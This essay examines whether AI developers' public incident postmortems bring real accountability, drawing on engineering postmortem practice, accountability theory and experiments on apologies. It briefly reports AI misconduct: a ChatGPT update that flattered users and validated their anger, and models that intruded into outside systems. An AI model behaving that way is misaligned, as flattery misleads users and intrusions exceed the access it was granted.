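# Do public incident postmortems from AI developers produce real accountability?

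## What a public postmortem is and what accountability requires

A public postmortem is a company's published account of what went wrong, why it happened, and what the company will change. For example, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an update to ChatGPT in late April 2025 made the chatbot flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger, why tests before launch missed this, and how the company would change its review process. AI developers now publish such accounts fairly often, and the question here is whether these accounts lead to lasting changes in how the companies work or mainly protect the companies' reputations.

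### From internal review to public post

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, remarked that OpenAI's post reminded him of a good outage postmortem. Outage postmortems predate chatbots and come from software operations, the work of keeping large online services running. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the company's 2016 handbook on that work, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the actions engineers took to resolve it, its root causes, and the follow-up actions meant to prevent a repeat. Teams at Google decide in advance which events require one, such as any loss of data. Senior engineers then check whether the draft analyzes the root cause deeply enough and whether the action plan is appropriate.

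Google's *Example Postmortem* fills in the template for an invented outage. Someone discovers a new Shakespeare sonnet, traffic to a Shakespeare search engine rises 88-fold, and the service goes down for 66 minutes. The impact section estimates 1.21 billion lost queries. The root cause is heavy load combined with a software flaw that wastes resources whenever a search term doesn't appear in Shakespeare's known works. The document also includes an almost minute-by-minute timeline and nine corrective actions, each with a type, an owner and a status. Only three of the actions are done. The postmortem's status is "Complete, action items in progress", which would also describe most postmortems when they are published.

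Google's engineers write postmortems under a "blameless" rule, which means they look for causes in the system and do not indict any person or team. Google traces the rule to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can be fatal. The argument for it is mostly that engineers who expect punishment leave out details. *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, an essay by the engineer John Allspaw on Kitchen Soap, describes a cycle in which these omissions leave managers unaware of how the work really gets done, which makes errors more likely. Allspaw thought engineers were still accountable under this approach, since Etsy expected those involved to give a full account and help with the remedy.

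Public postmortems have different writers and readers from internal ones. Practitioners write the internal versions and record the hypotheses they considered and the trade-offs they faced, according to Adaptive Capacity Labs' *What makes public posts about incidents different from analysis write-ups* (2021). The public versions are for customers and other outsiders. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *The Multiple Audiences and Purposes of Post-Incident Reviews* (2018) says companies design public postmortems to build trust with external readers, which the consultancy considers entirely reasonable for a business. A thin public post is therefore weak evidence of a thin internal review, because the company may have learned a great deal that it didn't publish.

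Readers of a public postmortem are also outside the company's process for following up on it. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) describes how teams at Google hold review sessions, track how fast they close each corrective action, and take important postmortems to directors and vice presidents. Somebody with authority can ask why an item is still open, but readers of a blog post don't have that authority.

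### Bovens's definition, applied to a blog post

People use "accountability" for almost anything they approve of in an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens proposed a narrower definition that can be checked against a case. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can pose questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office, or even a journalist. Bovens had European Union institutions in mind, but the definition works as well for a company.

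In a voluntary post, a developer identifies itself as the actor and explains what happened. It can also justify some of its decisions or admit that it has no justification. For example, OpenAI disclosed that some expert testers had found the model slightly "off" before launch, that it launched the model anyway because test users liked it, and that this was the wrong call.

A voluntary postmortem can still meet Bovens's requirement of obligation, because he accepts informal and even self-imposed duties, and gives voluntary audits as an example. His definition excludes an actor "at liberty to provide any account whatsoever". Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, has partly bound itself. It lists 18 public summaries going back to April 2011, and it undertakes to publish one whenever an event has broad and significant customer impact and meets further conditions, such as the failure of "a significant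 percentage" of certain requests. But Amazon decides what is significant. When Data Center Knowledge asked about an outage for which no summary had yet appeared, a spokesperson answered that the company does not publish one for every event.

A blog post is weakest on the requirement for a forum. Bovens wants the explanation to go to a specific forum that can debate it, not to be "a monologue without engagement". Outsiders can comment on a post. Willison had called OpenAI's earlier post on the same incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin", and a much fuller account followed within days. This resembles questioning, but OpenAI was free to ignore the criticism, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it had any effect. Readers can also pass judgment, but mostly on facts the company selected.

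For Bovens, accountability also requires the *possibility* of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them. This distinguishes it from merely providing information. He counts informal sanctions such as damaging publicity, and he allows for someone other than the forum to impose them. Defenders of public postmortems might argue that a post can lead to such sanctions, since customers can leave, newspapers can write about the incident, and a regulator can read the post and open a case. But each of these depends on someone else acting, with powers or alternatives that the post did not give them. Bovens left it an open, empirical question whether accountability to the general public is full accountability, because the public so often lacks the means to judge and to sanction. A post alone is what he calls transparency, which is necessary for accountability but not sufficient.

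### Learning, reputation and accountability

A postmortem may help the company or its competitors get better at avoiding the failure (learning), lead outsiders to trust the company more than they otherwise would (reputation), or provide accountability in Bovens's sense. It can serve one of these purposes well and the others badly. For example, competitors might learn a lot from a postmortem even if nobody holds the company accountable.

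Learning and accountability can also conflict. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and concluded that systems serving both goals are rare, because the goals call for opposite designs. If reports go to an agency that can fine the reporter, people stop volunteering them. Bovens appears to hold the opposite view, that the possibility of sanctions pushes organisations to look for better ways of working.

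Part of the conflict goes away if the sanction falls on the company rather than its engineers. Bovens notes that a forum can treat an organisation as a single actor without working out which official did what. A regulator could therefore penalise a company for failing to fix a known weakness, while the company leaves its engineers unpunished and willing to speak openly. But a company that expects plaintiffs to quote its postmortem in a lawsuit still has much the same motive to be vague as Allspaw's frightened engineer.

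### Two hypotheses and what they predict

Public postmortems may mark lasting process change or may be reputation management. Most of what an outsider sees in the first week fits both explanations, since a company would withdraw the faulty update, apologise, and describe the cause in some detail whether it wanted to fix its processes or calm its customers.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens a year later. If the post marked a lasting change, the new test or approval step should still be in use on newer models and under new deadlines. Later documents should mention it, even when the results are embarrassing. Similar failures should be rarer or smaller, or staff should be catching them before release. If the post was reputation management, updates should stop at about the time press coverage does, and the promises should prove too vague for anyone to say they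 were broken. The company should be writing mainly about failures that outsiders had already noticed. After the next failure through the same weakness, it should make similar promises while daily practice stays much the same, a pattern that scholars of organisations call decoupling.

Both hypotheses can be partly true of the same post. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's second handbook, recommends honest postmortems both to prevent repeat outages and to restore shaken trust. An unkept promise doesn't prove bad faith, either. Lunney and colleagues, drawing on thousands of postmortems at Google, name lack of follow-up as the most common shortcoming. Engineers there closed high-priority actions faster on average, but among the actions still open, those with the second-highest priority had been waiting almost as long as those with the lowest. This happened even though Google has owners,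 trackers and executive reviews for this work, so we should expect some slippage even from a company that means what it writes.

### Four questions for each commitment

Whole postmortems are hard to grade, because one post may contain a firm promise next to an empty one. It is easier to take each corrective commitment separately and ask:

1. Was it specific?
2. Could people outside the company check it?
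3. Is there evidence that the company did it?
4. Did the failure recur?

Much of this comes from engineering practice. Lunney and colleagues want a corrective action to be actionable, specific and bounded, meaning that the wording shows when the work is finished. "Investigate monitoring for this scenario" doesn't meet that standard, but an instruction to add an alert for when a service returns more than 1% errors does. Google's later chapter likewise criticizes words such as "improve" and recommends an end state that someone can verify. The second question is needed because people inside Google can check the bug tracker, but the public can't.

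In an invented case, a chatbot gives users wrong medicine doses, and its developer promises, "From July, we will run 500 dosage questions on every new model and publish the score." The promise easily passes the first question because it specifies a start date, a number of test questions and a visible product. It passes the second in part, because anyone can see whether a score appears, but outsiders cannot see the test questions or confirm that the developer ran them. On the third, suppose that after twelve months the developer has released four models and published scores for three. That is decent evidence of a practice, with one unexplained gap. On the fourth, suppose that in March the chatbot gave a parent the wrong dose for a child, and the developer then admitted that all 500 test questions had concerned adults. This counts as recurrence because the same kind of failure happened after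 a promised fix, even though the details differ.

If the developer had instead promised to "strengthen our medical safety testing", the exercise would have stopped at the first question, because no later fact could show that the developer had broken the promise.

The answers are more useful kept separate than combined into a score. In the invented case, the company mostly kept its promise but the failure still recurred, which suggests that the fix was aimed at the wrong problem. A company could also break its promise and see no repeat of the failure.

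### Why attribution is hard

Even a good set of answers does not show that the postmortem caused anything, which is the main difficulty with the evidence. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter and agree) to its launch process. It said it already had research under way on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that this research was not yet part of that process. OpenAI might have added the tests within months anyway. Or the failure itself may have forced the change, in which case a purely internal review would have worked just as well. The case counts in favour of public postmortems only if *publishing* the account made the change more likely, faster or more durable.

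The Google chapter describes how faulty automation once erased the disks of an entire class of Google's servers around the world. A similar incident three years later was far less damaging, which Google credits to the corrective actions from the original postmortem. This is good evidence that postmortems can work, though they may make a recurrence milder rather than prevent it. But the evidence rests on Google's own judgment and concerns an internal postmortem rather than a public one.

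An absence of repeats is even harder to interpret. Laura Nolan (2021), in *Gazing into the VOID*, an essay on a new public database of software incidents, points out that nobody can count incidents that don't occur. She adds that incidents seldom repeat exactly but "do often rhyme", so someone has to decide what counts as the same failure.

A year without a repeat failure is weak evidence that a fix worked. Suppose a failure strikes at random, once every two years on average. The chance of a year without one is about 61% without a fix and about 78% with a fix that halves the rate. A failure-free year is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely with the fix as without it. An observer would need several such years, with use of the product roughly constant, before the record meant much, and AI developers replace their models far too often for that.

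Unreported failures make it even harder to tell whether a company has improved. Nolan warns that public incident reports are not necessarily unbiased or complete. If the company fixes nothing and publishes a random half of its failures, outsiders have a 78% chance of seeing a year with no reported failures, the same chance as if it had halved its failures and published them all. To distinguish these cases, outsiders need failures that users can see for themselves or an investigator with access to the company's internal records.

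## Why companies disclose failures: theories of apology, reputation and credible signals

A company that publishes a postmortem gives critics, competitors and potential plaintiffs information they can use against it. Public relations scholars, sociologists and economists have tried to explain why a company might publish one anyway, and their explanations differ on whether it will keep the promises it makes in the postmortem.

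### Repairing an image

The communication scholar William Benoit (1997), in *Image repair discourse and crisis communication*, argued that a company's image is in danger only when people hold it responsible for an act and also find the act offensive. What people believe matters more than what happened. A company in this position can choose among five strategies:

- **Denial.** The company rejects the accusation or blames someone else. Exxon's chair blamed state officials and the Coast Guard for delays in cleaning up the Exxon Valdez oil spill.
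- **Evasion of responsibility.** The company pleads provocation, an accident, good intentions, or a lack of information or control.
- **Reducing offensiveness.** The company makes the act look less bad, for example by playing down the damage, pointing to its own good record or compensating victims. An Exxon official counted 300 dead birds when Alaska had retrieved tens of thousands.
- **Corrective action.** The company repairs the damage or promises to prevent a repeat.
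- **Mortification.** The company confesses and asks for forgiveness.

An open letter from AT&T's chairman is the closest of Benoit's examples to a modern postmortem. Writing after long-distance service to and from New York City broke down, the chairman apologised, promised "a thorough examination of all of our facilities and practices", and announced billions in spending on reliability. AT&T had first tried to shift the blame, and Benoit thought that accepting the blame probably helped.

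Promising corrective action is therefore one way for a company to repair its image. Benoit recommends it even for companies that are not at fault. The makers of Tylenol, for example, denied responsibility for deaths from poisoned capsules but still introduced tamper-resistant packaging. Benoit also warned that the strategy can backfire if the company breaks its promise, though this requires somebody to notice. Newspapers did notice that Exxon's cleanup was not "swift" or "competent", as the company had claimed.

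Benoit mostly catalogued responses, while Timothy Coombs, another communication scholar, wanted to predict which would work. He built situational crisis communication theory on experiments about how people assign blame. It sorts crises into three groups: those where the public sees the company as a victim (natural disasters, product tampering), those where it blames the company a little (accidents from technical error) and those where it blames the company heavily (accidents from human error, deliberate misconduct). A history of similar crises, or of treating people badly, moves a crisis into the next group. Coombs advises companies to first tell people how to protect themselves and what is being done to prevent a repeat. The more blame a company faces, the more responsibility it should then accept, with responses ranging from denial through excuses to compensation and a full apology. Apologising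 more than the situation demands costs more without protecting the company's reputation any better, and may convince people that the crisis is worse than they had thought.

Coombs's theory implies that human errors do much more damage to a company's reputation than technical ones, which gives a company worried about its reputation a reason to favour technical causes in its root-cause analysis. It could write "the training process had an unexpected side effect" instead of "we launched it although testers had doubts". Google's blameless rule also discourages engineers from naming people, though for a different reason, and readers of a published postmortem can't easily tell which motive shaped it.

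Researchers disagree on which of Benoit's strategies works best. An experiment in *Prescribing versus describing* favoured reducing offensiveness, whereas Bagley, Stein and colleagues argue in *No Excuses* for mortification and corrective action.

### Decoupling

Image repair theories treat the company as choosing a message. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) describes a less deliberate process. It argues that organisations adopt many departments, policies and programmes without evidence that they are effective, because society has come to regard them as proper and adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. In one of its examples, concern about safety grows, professions and programmes form around it, and organisations incorporate them.

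The demands of daily work often conflict with the official structure. Organisations cope by decoupling, which means they keep the structure but let the work go on much as before. Suppose an AI developer responds to a failure by setting up a launch review board. The board has a charter and meets every month, but the product team still decides when to launch and sends the board the paperwork afterwards. The developer's postmortem could describe this board without saying anything false.

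Meyer and Rowan didn't regard this as fraud. People inside such an organisation generally assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and may work hard on that assumption. Close inspection could undermine it, so managers avoid looking too closely, as do many of the outsiders who are supposed to check. On this account, a developer might sincerely announce a reform and still believe in it a year later without ever having measured whether it changed anything.

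Decoupling should be harder where outsiders can judge the product. Meyer and Rowan pointed out that customers and governments can inspect each automobile, but that it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. Customers can likewise check a promise of fewer outages, since they will notice if the service goes down. Outsiders would have more difficulty checking whether a company had kept a promise to give safety more weight in launch decisions.

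### Repairing trust takes more than an apology

In *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (2009), the management scholars Gillespie and Dietz propose four stages for a full recovery of trust: an immediate response, a diagnosis, reforms, and an evaluation of whether the reforms worked. They focus on employees' trust in their employer. Employees are a narrower audience than the public, but they often know enough to recognize a false diagnosis and can tell others.

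A company's immediate response to a failure should acknowledge it, express regret and announce an investigation, but leave the causes for later. Gillespie and Dietz expect a diagnosis to damage trust if it comes too early or too late. After the 2005 fire at BP's Texas City refinery, early accounts blamed mistakes by individual employees, but the official investigation then found management lapses, poor maintenance and unclear responsibilities. AI developers that publish a root cause within days run the same risk. A later correction may be a better sign than a first account that never changes.

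Gillespie and Dietz also separate reforms that constrain bad behaviour from gestures that demonstrate good qualities, such as apologies and reparations. Demonstrations work better after failures of competence than after failures of integrity. People accept that a competent organisation sometimes fails, but a dishonest organisation can also behave well when it suits it, so constraints should persuade more after a failure of integrity. If a developer's tests missed a fault, better tests may be an adequate answer. If its managers knew about the fault and launched anyway, better tests don't address the problem, and the developer needs a constraint that would stop managers from doing so again.

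*After the Fall* (Pfarrer, DeCelles and colleagues, 2008) covers corrupt or unethical acts and a wider set of stakeholders, including customers, investors, regulators and the media. Its model also has four stages, each based on a question stakeholders want answered: what happened, why it happened, how the organisation should be punished, and what has changed. A typical postmortem answers the first two and part of the last, but leaves out punishment. In this model, stakeholders may dismiss an explanation as "cheap talk" until the organisation has accepted a penalty in proportion to the offence. If the official penalty seems too light, they add their own through boycotts and bad press.

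Pfarrer and colleagues also ask whether the changes are real or "window dressing", and expect trouble for an organisation that announces reforms it never carries out. But both models end with restored trust or legitimacy, which depend on what people think. An organisation could regain either without fixing much if outsiders couldn't see what it had changed. The evidence is also limited, because both papers offer propositions for others to test, although Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey, in *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation*, later applied the two models to a UK utility firm after a fraud and data manipulation scandal.

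### When silence looks like guilt

Economists start by asking what a sensible reader should conclude when a company says nothing. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman who shows a chart on which one model has low lifetime costs. A sensible buyer will wonder about the charts the salesman didn't show.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that suspicion of silence can make every company reveal how much harm it caused. Suppose everyone knows that five companies have each had a failure, with harm scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, but not which company has which score. Each company can prove its own score. If all five stay silent, readers assume the average, 50, so the companies at 0 and 25 gain by publishing. The average among the remaining three is now 75, so the company at 50 publishes too. That raises the average to 87.5, and the company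 at 75 publishes. Only the company at 100 stays silent, and readers can infer its score.

This argument implies that nobody would need to require disclosure. But it assumes that companies can withhold evidence but not forge it, that publishing costs nothing, and that readers know the evidence exists. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens without the last assumption. Imagine 100 AI developers, ten of which had a serious failure this year that no outsider saw. If all 100 say nothing, a reader should put the chance that any given developer is hiding a failure at 10%, which is too low to do much damage, whereas a developer that confesses removes all doubt that it had one. The other 90 can't easily set themselves apart by proving that nothing went wrong.

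Users can see that a chatbot has begun to flatter them, so the company's silence would look bad, but they can't see a model misbehave in an internal test. Dye's argument therefore implies that companies will mostly explain failures that outsiders have already noticed, even if no one is unusually dishonest. The argument also applies to the details within a post. No outsider would have known to ask whether OpenAI's testers had found the sycophantic model slightly "off". Publishing this is some evidence of OpenAI's candour, though the company may have worried that an employee would reveal it anyway.

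### When a promise is worth believing

Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies to facts that a company can prove when it publishes. A company can't prove then that it will keep a promise about next year, so readers need another reason to believe it. Economists usually look for a sacrifice that an insincere speaker would be unwilling to make.

*Apologies as Signals* (Ho, 2012) models apologies between people who differ in two traits that others can't observe directly, which we might think of as competence and goodwill. Apologies turn out to be more frequent in long relationships, early in relationships, and between well-matched partners. In an article for VoxEU, Ho writes that an apology with flowers works better the more the flowers cost. "It wasn't my fault" is perhaps the least effective apology because it is the easiest to make, unless the speaker can prove it in a way that would be hard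 to fake.

An invented example shows how this applies to corrective commitments. After a failure, a company can promise a fix or stay silent. Silence has a payoff of 0, and a promise that readers believe has a payoff of 6. Carrying out the fix subtracts 2 from the payoff of a committed company, which already has most of the staff and tools, and 10 from that of an uncommitted one. A company can also promise the fix and do nothing. Outsiders then expose it with probability *p*, which subtracts 20 from its payoff.

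| What the firm does | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed firm promises and fixes | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Uncommitted firm promises and fixes | 6 − 10 = −4 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| Uncommitted firm promises and does nothing | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| Either firm stays silent | 0 | 0 |

When *p* is 0.1, lying brings in 6 against an expected penalty of 2, so both firms make the same promise and readers learn nothing from it. When *p* is 0.5, the expected penalty rises to 10, so the uncommitted firm stays silent and readers can infer that a firm making the promise will keep it. The switch comes at *p* = 0.3, where the expected penalty equals the gain from lying. The committed firm's behavior also depends on the penalty, since below *p* = 0.1 it too would do better to skip the fix.

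Readers who understand this will discount promises when *p* is low. If half the firms are committed but all of them promise, a promise might be worth 3 instead of 6, and a committed firm would net only 1. If outsiders could check, it would net 4. A committed firm should therefore want verification, at least if the checks are accurate. If inspectors wrongly accused it one time in five, the expected loss of 4 would wipe out its gain.

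### What happens if disclosure brings punishment

Now add a legal cost for disclosing at all, because plaintiffs or regulators can use the postmortem as evidence. The committed firm was making 4. Once the legal cost exceeds 4, it stays silent as well. At *p* = 0.5 it was the only firm still making promises, so the law has silenced exactly the firm that would have kept its word. (This assumes that the fix pays only through reputation. A company that wanted the fix anyway might make it quietly, and outsiders would lose the information but not the improvement.)

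Doctors face the same calculation. Ho writes, in a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Economics of apologies* (2014), that doctors often hesitate to apologise for fear of lawsuits, although patients most often sue out of anger, sometimes because they received no apology. When Ho was writing, 36 US states had passed laws encouraging doctors to apologise.

Some sanctions can still encourage honest disclosure. The penalty of 20 falls only on false promises and makes honest ones believable. A penalty for concealment can also help. Suppose hidden failures come to light 40% of the time and the firm then loses 15, so that silence is worth −6 instead of 0. The committed firm will now disclose unless the legal cost exceeds 10. The uncommitted firm will simply lie if *p* is still 0.1. But if *p* rises to 0.6 and we leave out the legal cost, lying and silence are each worth −6 and an honest fix is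 worth −4, so the uncommitted firm does best by fixing the problem. In this example, changing that firm's behavior takes both a penalty for concealment and a good chance of exposing false promises.

### Where the theories disagree

A company that followed Benoit or Coombs only to protect its image would prefer vague promises, and Meyer and Rowan would expect it to limit outside inspection anyway. The signalling model implies that companies committed to change will instead set dates, publish results and invite outsiders to inspect them. Checkable promises should therefore be a sign that a company intends to change, and refusing an easy, accurate check should count against it.

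The theories disagree more sharply about sanctions. Pfarrer and colleagues think that accepting punishment speeds an organisation's recovery, whereas the economic argument is that punishing companies for disclosing failures discourages disclosure. Much of this conflict disappears because Pfarrer and colleagues assume the public already knows about the offence, so the company can't avoid a penalty by keeping it secret. The case for leniency is strongest for failures that outsiders would never have found.

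Gillespie and Dietz add that constraints persuade people more when an organisation adopts them voluntarily, because it may comply with an imposed rule only to avoid the penalty. In the worked example, it makes no difference who arranged the check. But Gillespie and Dietz are asking what employees will believe about their employer's character, which may matter little to a regulator that wants the fault fixed.

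A company thinking only of its image has little reason to publish a follow-up, and even Gillespie and Dietz consider evaluation helpful rather than essential for restoring trust. But the argument about silence does give companies a reason to publish one. A developer that never mentioned a failure may have had none, but one that promised a new test by July can't plausibly have nothing to report in August. Readers can therefore fairly assume the worst when a follow-up is missing, though not when a postmortem is, provided the promise was specific enough for them to know what is missing.

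## Experiments on apologies, promises and disclosure

Researchers have tested parts of these theories by showing people a failure, varying what the culprit says about it, and measuring the effect on trust, spending or blame. None of these experiments followed an organisation to see whether it changed, so we can't learn from them whether companies keep the promises in their postmortems. They do provide some evidence of what a company could gain by publishing one, and in several, people trusted or spent more although nobody had fixed anything.

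### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a job interview in which the recruiter told the applicant that her references had accused her of filing an incorrect tax return. In half of the videos, the references blamed her poor knowledge of the tax code (a failure of competence), and in the other half they said she had done it on purpose (a failure of integrity). The applicant then either apologised, accepting responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

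On a seven-point scale, the students rated how likely they were to hire her. A separate pilot group of 71 students gave ratings just before and just after the accusation, without hearing her response.

| Accusation | Before | After accusation | After apology | After denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Integrity | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

After the integrity accusation, denial scored 0.88 points higher than apology, a little over half a standard deviation. After the competence accusation, apology scored only 0.34 points higher than denial, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The differences were larger when students rated the applicant's integrity. When she was accused of incompetence, they rated her integrity 5.32 if she apologized and 4.27 if she denied it. When she was accused of dishonesty, they rated it 2.73 if she apologized and 4.39 if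 she denied it. This pattern was not significant in ratings of her competence or in a general measure of willingness to take a risk on her.

Kim and colleagues' explanation starts from much the same asymmetry that Gillespie and Dietz described. People regard someone who has hit one home run as a home run hitter even after a strikeout, and someone who has embezzled once as an embezzler from then on. An apology admits the act and signals an intention to do better, but the admission does far more damage when the act was dishonest.

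In a second experiment, 444 students also read a memo reporting that the state accounting board had investigated and found the applicant either guilty or innocent. When the board found her guilty of the incompetence accusation, students rated her integrity at 2.62 if she had denied it and 4.60 if she had apologised. For the integrity accusation, the two ratings were 2.72 and 2.63, so the lie did no further harm to her perceived integrity. Kim and colleagues worried that this rewards false denials, but students were much less willing to hire the guilty applicant who had lied (2.82) than the one who had apologised (4.07).

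These findings concern one job applicant, and companies have usually received different advice. Fuoli et al. note in *Denial outperforms apology* that crisis communication scholars have generally considered apology the best way to restore a company's image.

### The incentive to call a failure technical

The applicant had filed the same tax return in every video, and only the accusers' description changed. Kim and colleagues concluded that many violations are ambiguous enough to be described as failures of either competence or integrity. If apologies work better for competence failures, a company that has decided to apologise gains by describing an integrity failure as a technical mistake.

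AI developers may have the same incentive after an alignment failure, in which a model behaves in ways they did not intend. They can write about a misconfigured test environment and say little about what the model then did. Anthropic, for instance, first described its models' intrusions into outside systems as an operational matter.

But the gain may be smaller than it looks. Among applicants who apologised and whom the board then found guilty, the competence description raised perceived integrity from 2.63 to 4.60 but lowered perceived competence from 5.78 to 4.30. Willingness to hire hardly changed (4.21 against 4.07), whereas in the first experiment, where guilt stayed uncertain, the competence description raised it by a full point. A developer that sells reliability to hospitals or banks might not want to seem more honest if it also seems less competent.

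The description also came from the applicant's accusers, and she responded to it. Readers may be more suspicious when the company supplies the flattering version, but Kim and colleagues didn't test that. People also might not treat a model's deceptive behaviour as a sign that its developer is dishonest. They might just conclude that the developer is bad at training models.

A technical explanation can be true even if the company had an incentive to give it. AI systems often fail for technical reasons, and an honest investigator would report them. A better sign of candor is whether the company also explains the human decisions around the fault, as OpenAI did when it admitted launching the sycophantic update despite some testers' doubts.

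### Which parts of an apology count

Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016), in *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*, divided apologies into six components and showed them to people singly and in combination, along with a scenario about a breach of trust. Apologies with more components worked better. The two experiments had 755 participants, according to *The six elements of an effective apology, according to science* (2016), an Ohio State University press release. Each component mattered as much after a failure of competence as after a failure of integrity, though participants were less willing overall to accept an apology for an integrity failure.

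*Effective Apologies Include Six Elements*, a research summary from the Association for Psychological Science, lists the three most important components of an apology as an acknowledgement of responsibility, an explanation and an offer of repair. A standard postmortem contains the first two and something close to the third, although "repair" here means making good the damage and most postmortems promise prevention instead. A company that follows the engineering template because it wants to learn will therefore also produce a fairly effective apology, so it is hard to infer a company's motive from the format of its post.

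Participants in these experiments only read apologies and had no stake in the outcome. According to the Association for Psychological Science, De Cremer and colleagues found that people react less positively to an apology than they expect to. Ratings of hypothetical apologies may therefore overstate how well real ones work.

### Promises and lies in a repeated game

In *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), 262 people played seven rounds of a game for money. In each round the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then appeared to decide how much to return. The partner was following a script that returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every round after that. Participants saw what the partner would have returned even when they kept their money.

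The researchers divided participants into eight groups of 30 to 39 people and varied the partner's handwritten messages. Before the first two rounds, half the participants received false assurances that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, participants received a promise to "always return $9 every round, including the last one", an apology, both or neither.

| Effect on the chance of passing (percentage points) | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
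|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise alone | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Apology alone | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Earlier deception alone | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |

(The long-run figures are projections from a statistical model. None of the apology figures is statistically significant, and nor is the promise figure for round 6.)

The promise had its largest effect in round 3, when the partner had not yet returned anything. Participants trusted the promise before they had seen any change in behaviour. The effect then shrank because participants who had received no promise also saw the partner behaving well and came to trust them. In the long run, good behaviour alone built as much trust as good behaviour with a promise.

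If the partner had lied in the first two rounds, the immediate effect of a promise fell from 58 points to about 7. The researchers calculated that deceptive partners would have earned more in those two rounds, an average of $12.10 a round against $8.53 for the others. But their projected long-run earnings were lower, at about $5.50 a round against $8.

The apology may have failed because it was a poor one. The partner wrote "I really screwed up" and said sorry, but gave no explanation and offered no money back. Schweitzer and colleagues also point out that the apology in Kim's experiment included a statement that the violation would not happen again. Part of that apology's apparent effect may therefore have come from a promise.

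These results encourage a company to be honest only if its audience is as well informed as the participants were. The participants had a specific promise, could check it within minutes, every round and at no cost, and caught every lie. The promise would easily have passed the first two of the four questions, and the script ensured that the partner kept it. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this design favours the recovery of trust. They didn't test what happens when a partner makes the promise and then breaks it.

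### Apologies to Uber riders

Ho's signalling model treats an apology as credible when it is costly. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) later tested that idea on 1.5 million Uber riders in six large markets in 2017. Riders entered the experiment after an unusually late arrival, generally 10 to 15 minutes or more behind Uber's first estimate. A separate analysis had suggested that such a trip cut a rider's later spending by 5–10%.

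An hour after the trip, Uber sent most of these riders an email. The researchers tested four messages, each with and without a $5 coupon: no apology, a basic apology, an apology admitting that the estimate was Uber's fault, and an apology with a commitment ("we're working hard to give you arrival times that you can count on"). They then tracked each rider's spending for 84 days.

Apologies without a coupon had almost no effect on riders' spending. Over the next week, riders who got the basic apology spent an average of $45.86, compared with $45.42 in the control group, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for riders' characteristics. By day 84, the emails without a coupon had slightly reduced spending when the researchers pooled the three wordings, with separate estimates between 0.6% and 1.4%. Coupons raised first-week spending by 0.8% to 1.5% after subtracting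 their cost, and adding an apology to the coupon made no clear difference.

Only about 30% of recipients opened emails of this kind, so an apology may have a larger effect on people who read it than these averages suggest. Still, the rival ride service Via also found no significant effect from an apology without a coupon in its own experiment. On an auction website, by contrast, apologies worked better than money at persuading customers to change a bad rating. Halperin and colleagues note that changing a rating requires very little of the customer.

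The coupons did not make Uber's estimates more accurate. The researchers assigned riders to groups at random, so all groups could expect the same service afterwards, but riders with coupons spent more. A company can therefore win back some business by compensating customers without fixing the underlying fault.

Repeated apologies worked less well. Among some riders who had a second or third late trip, the researchers randomly chose who would get another apology. A first apology with a coupon had raised spending in the following week by about 2%. A second had no significant effect, and a third reduced spending compared with that of riders who also had three late trips but received only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues think that customers treat an apology as a promise to do better and judge the company more harshly when it fails again. A simpler possible explanation is that a third apology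 reminds riders how often their trips have been late.

Either way, customers penalized the company slightly when the problem recurred, which gives some support to the idea that a string of similar postmortems would eventually hurt a company. But every rider had experienced the late trips firsthand, whereas most chatbot users will not know whether the weakness behind last year's failure has caused another one.

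### Revealing bad news first

Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when a person or organisation reveals its own wrongdoing before someone else does. Experiments have repeatedly found that audiences judge the culprit more kindly as a result, though most of these experiments use invented scenarios.

In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) asked what a confession needs to contain. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian undergraduates read about an anti-corruption politician whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some learned of it from an oversight committee and others from the politician. In some versions, the politician also explained that he was coming forward to avoid breaking the public's trust, or that he had found the problem through an "extensive investigation".

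Neither addition revealed anything substantially new about the donation. When the researchers combined this experiment with five others, both additions made the culprit seem more trustworthy and credible, though not more expert. The benefits appeared even when the culprit had done nothing to repair the harm.

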